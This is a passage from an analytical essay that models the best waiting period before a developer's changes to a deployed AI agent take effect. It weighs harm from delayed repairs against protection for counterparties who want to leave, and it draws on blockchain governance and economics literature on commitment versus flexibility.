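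- τ (tau) is the typical time that counterparties take to get out.

The first term grows with the delay, while the second shrinks because e^(−D/τ) is the share of counterparties still exposed when the change takes effect. If τ is five days, 37% are still exposed after five days and 14% after ten. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) uses a similar curve for the time people take to install updates, but that curve is also an assumption, and the paper doesn't cover how long people take to leave an AI agent.

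One more day of delay adds k in waiting harm and prevents (E/τ) × e^(−D/τ) in losses from unwelcome changes. The best delay is the one at which these are equal:

best delay = τ × ln(E ÷ kτ)

If kτ is at least as large as E, the best delay is zero, because even the first day costs more than it saves.

The closest published model is in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), where Elem and Talmon compare ways of stopping attacks on blockchain services. For each kind of attack, they multiply the time needed to contain it by the damage it does per day, and add the disruption to uninvolved users. They weight this total by the probability of the attack, then add a fixed penalty for having an emergency power at all, since people may distrust it even if nobody uses it. They don't model counterparties who leave before a change. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) derives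 the best length for a time lock by balancing two opposing effects, but it concerns the signatures that release somebody's own bitcoin.

### A worked example

Suppose τ is five days, and there is a 10% chance each year of an unwelcome change that would cost counterparties $20 million if none of them could leave. E is then $2 million. Four ordinary flaws turn up each year, and each does $10,000 of harm a day, so k is $40,000. A severe flaw turns up once every five years and does $1 million of harm a day, which adds $200,000 to k.

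| Flaws that have to wait | k | Best delay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $40,000 | 11.5 days | $0.66 million |
| Severe | $200,000 | 3.5 days | $1.69 million |
| Both, with one length | $240,000 | 2.6 days | $1.81 million |

The best single length is shorter than both 11.5 and 3.5 days, because each day of delay now adds both kinds of harm from waiting but prevents no more unwelcome changes than before.

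The best single length also saves only about 9% compared with no delay at all, which would cost $2 million a year. A seven-day delay for everything would cost $2.17 million and an 11.5-day delay $2.96 million, both more than having no delay.

Suppose that ordinary repairs wait 11.5 days and repairs of severe flaws take effect at once. The cost is $0.66 million plus the cost of any abuse of the fast route, which saves $1.15 million compared with the best single length before counting abuse. If each abuse costs $20 million, the fast route is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 5.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of abuse. Even if a dishonest developer always tried the fast route first, the chance of an attempt is only 10% a year, so a reviewer who stopped half of these attempts would be good enough.

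A reviewer takes time, though. In the cases that Elem and Talmon verified, councils and committees typically contained an attack within 60 to 90 minutes of detecting it. A delay of that length would add at most $12,500 a year in waiting harm. A council that needed 24 hours would add $200,000 a year and lower the acceptable chance of abuse to 4.8%.

An unreliable fast route is much worse than a slow one. Elem and Talmon report a success rate of 54.4% for councils and committees, based on nine cases. If the fast route failed in half of all emergencies and those repairs had to wait 11.5 days, it would lose its advantage. The developer could recover some of that advantage by cutting the ordinary delay to about five days, but the acceptable chance of abuse would then be only 1.9%.

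Security researchers have used a similar approach to decide when to install patches. A patch becomes safer to install as other people try it, while an unpatched system becomes more likely to be attacked. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) recommends installing the patch when these two risks are equal. But when the risks are added together, as in the model here, the total usually isn't lowest where they are equal. For ordinary flaws, the equal-risk rule would give a delay of 8.7 days instead of 11.5.

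### Changing the assumptions

The last column below shows the added yearly chance of abuse at which a fast route for severe flaws stops being worthwhile.

| Assumption | Best delay, ordinary flaws only | Best single length | Acceptable chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.5 days | 2.6 days | 5.8% |
| Leaving typically takes 1 day | 3.9 days | 2.1 days | 2.8% |
| Leaving typically takes 10 days | 16.1 days | 0 | 4.8% |
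| Chance of an unwelcome change is 1% a year | 0 | 0 | no fast route needed |
| Chance of an unwelcome change is 50% a year | 19.6 days | 10.6 days | 13.8% |
| Severe flaw does $10 million of harm a day | 11.5 days | 0 | 6.7% |
| Stopping the agent cuts a severe flaw's cost to $50,000 a day | 11.5 days | 10.4 days | 0.5% |

Being able to stop the agent without waiting does the most to make a single waiting period workable. If stopping it costs $50,000 a day in lost service and prevents the $1 million of harm, a 10.4-day wait for all other changes costs $0.77 million a year. Adding a fast route for repairs would save only another $0.11 million, which is hardly worth the risk that the route would be abused.

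The power to stop the agent must not expire while people still use the agent. Balancer, a trading service on Ethereum, gave its operators only a limited period in which they could pause each of its pools of money. When attackers struck in November 2025, that period had ended for some older pools, so the operators couldn't pause them, according to Elem and Talmon. The operators could still pause newer pools, and doing so limited the losses there.

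In this example, as people take longer to leave, the best delay for ordinary flaws rises to a maximum of 18.4 days and then falls. It reaches zero when leaving typically takes 50 days, because waiting for people to leave would then do more harm than good. If one delay has to cover both kinds of flaw, the maximum is 3.1 days. A developer could abuse this result by making its agent hard to leave and then arguing that a delay is pointless.

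Exit time can also be a deliberate choice. Pai and Resnick explain that blockchains have to limit how quickly validators can leave, because changing membership too fast makes the system less secure. Making it harder to leave also makes people less willing to join.

The best delay also depends on the shape of the exit curve. In the model, some counterparties leave almost immediately. If all of them needed exactly nine days, like the invoice-checking firm, a shorter delay would protect nobody. Nine days would then be the best delay for ordinary flaws alone. With both kinds of flaw, a nine-day delay would cost $2.16 million, and the developer would do better with no delay.

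The model probably understates the benefit of a long delay because it keeps the chance of an unwelcome change fixed, even though a developer has less to gain from betraying its customers if most of them can leave first.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Raising the yearly chance of an unwelcome change from 1% to 50% increases the best delay for ordinary flaws from zero to almost 20 days. Few AI agents have had time locks, so there is no record to estimate that chance from.

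The harm from waiting is also hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon studied 601 attacks on blockchain services in which somebody could have intervened, and found that fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of the losses. Several quiet years are therefore weak evidence of the average loss. They fit the losses to a power law with an exponent of about 1.33, which would imply infinite variance. The exact exponent is doubtful, because they treat a test result of p < 0.001 as confirming the fit, when such a low value in this kind of test normally counts against it. The concentration of losses in a few attacks doesn't depend on the exponent.

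He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, ask what rule to choose when the probabilities are unknown. A principal, such as a company's headquarters, sets limits for a manager who knows how much investment is needed but always wants more than headquarters does. The principal wants to minimize its worst possible loss. Among rules that don't involve chance, the best choice depends on the size of the manager's bias. If the bias is at most half the range of possible needs, the principal can do no better than let the manager choose any amount in that range. If the bias is larger, the principal should fix a single amount.

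A randomized rule can do better. The manager can always choose a low default amount but can never choose an amount slightly above it. Sometimes the manager can also choose from a higher range, whose limits the principal draws at random. When the bias is exactly half the range, even a simple lottery between two rules reduces the worst loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

For an AI agent, the default would correspond to the ordinary wait, and the higher range to a much faster route. There would be no slightly faster option, because a developer without a real emergency would be tempted to use it. This resembles an ordinary delay with an emergency route that is hard to qualify for. The random limits are harder to copy, because counterparties couldn't plan around a delay set by lottery.

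### Strangers to the agreement

The developer and its counterparties can agree on a delay that suits both but harms other people. Suppose each ordinary flaw in the worked example also does $30,000 of harm a day to strangers, such as people in photographs that users send to the agent. A developer that counts only its counterparties' losses still chooses a delay of 11.5 days, and the strangers lose $1.38 million a year while repairs are delayed. Counting the strangers' losses too would reduce the best delay to 4.6 days.

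Strangers can't protect themselves by leaving, as the women in Grok's pictures found. They also never accepted the risk in return for a more trustworthy agent. Averaging their losses with everyone else's is therefore hard to justify, especially if the harm is irreversible. It would be fairer to limit the delay for any repair that protects strangers to what is safe for them, even if a longer delay would minimize total losses.

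Changes that expose strangers to more risk, such as relaxing a filter, should still wait, because a week's notice might give a regulator or campaign group time to object.

### Commitment and flexibility

The economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a similar choice in personal saving. Somebody wants to save for later but expects to be tempted to spend too much now. Locking all the money away would prevent this, but the person may have a genuine need to spend that nobody can predict. The model compares what the person values beforehand with what they value when the time comes:

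beforehand: θ × value of spending now + value of saving

when tempted: θ × value of spending now + β × value of saving

Here θ is how urgent the need is, which only the person will know, and β is a number between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning stronger temptation. For an override delay, spending now corresponds to changing the agent quickly, θ to how urgent the change is, and β to how much weight the developer gives its counterparties' interests.

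With only two levels of urgency, low and high, the best rule treats them alike if

β ≤ low urgency ÷ high urgency

A single waiting period for severe and ordinary flaws is therefore best when the developer's temptation is strong compared with the difference in urgency between them. In the worked example, a severe flaw does 100 times as much harm a day as an ordinary one. If daily harm measures urgency, a single period would be best only if the developer gave its counterparties' interests at most 1% of their proper weight. A developer that means to betray its counterparties might give their interests that little weight, but most developers presumably care more about keeping their customers.

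Amador and colleagues prove that when urgency varies continuously, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. People who claim an urgency above a certain threshold are all treated the same, because those with the greatest needs would otherwise spend too much. The equivalent for an AI agent is a minimum delay that no unverified claim of urgency can shorten. In the savings model, the minimum should rise as temptation gets stronger, so a less trustworthy developer should have a longer minimum delay.

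Roughly, a minimum wait alone is the best rule only if the probability of a given level of urgency does not fall too steeply as urgency increases. An agent with many minor flaws, a few disastrous ones and little in between could easily violate this condition.

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which an upper limit on spending fails. A manager needs to spend either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and headquarters would always prefer 0.1 less. If headquarters allows only two amounts, 0.4 and 0.9, the manager chooses the one that headquarters wants in each case. No upper limit can achieve this, because a limit of 0.9, which gives the right result when the need is high, lets the manager spend 0.5 when it is low. Similarly, allowing only two fixed delays can work better than setting a minimum delay and letting the developer choose anything longer.

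All these results assume that no outsider can verify how urgent the need is. Amador and colleagues point out that if one could, a contract could depend on the urgency, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. An emergency council is an imperfect version of that outsider. It has to judge some cases as they arise because the developer can't list every emergency in advance. Halac and Yared make a similar observation about fiscal constitutions, which can't prescribe a policy for every shock.

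Amador and colleagues also apply their model to choices that affect other people, such as how much to spend on the appearance of one's house. People who ignore the benefit to their neighbours spend too little, and a required minimum can help. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a legal minimum speed for repairs that protect strangers, since the developer and its counterparties have little reason to impose one on themselves.

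### The case for a single length

Some developers use one length anyway. Treehouse, a financial service on a blockchain, delays all its governance actions by five days. It says this gives users time to notice a change, evaluate it and withdraw, and that someone who steals an administrator's key has to wait as long as everyone else. A user needs to remember only one number, whereas under a tiered delay they would also have to find out which changes belong in which tier and who can move changes between tiers.

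A single waiting period is also hard to game. The developer gains nothing by calling a redesign a repair, splitting a large change into small ones, or attaching an unpopular change to an urgent fix. There is no emergency route, so no council can approve a false emergency.

Applying the same delay to every power also avoids gaps like the one at UPCX, which delayed withdrawals and governance proposals but not its administrators' actions, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). The paper recommends holding periods that apply uniformly to every layer of control, though the delays wouldn't all have to be the same length to close the gap.

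*Phoenix* (2021) describes an even stricter arrangement for storing cryptocurrency. The user chooses the withdrawal delay when creating the vault, and nobody can ever change it. This prevents disputes about who may shorten the delay, but a user who chooses badly is stuck with it. That may be acceptable when the person who chooses the delay also suffers the consequences. A permanently fixed delay would be risky for an AI agent, because the best length depends so much on guesses.

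Economic theory supports a single length when the developer's claims are very unreliable. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates a classical result about an expert who knows how much is needed but always wants more than the decision-maker does. When the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the decision-maker should let the expert choose up to a limit if the expert's bias is less than half the width of that range. If the bias is larger, the decision-maker should ignore the expert and always take the same action. Counterparties are in a similar position if they can't verify the developer's evidence and everyone on the council works for the developer.

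A single waiting period is therefore most attractive when the developer can stop the agent immediately without much harm, the parties dealing with it can leave quickly, and no independent person could check whether an emergency is real. An agent that books hotels for other software might qualify if its customers could easily switch to a rival, but an agent that people can't safely do without for a few days would not.
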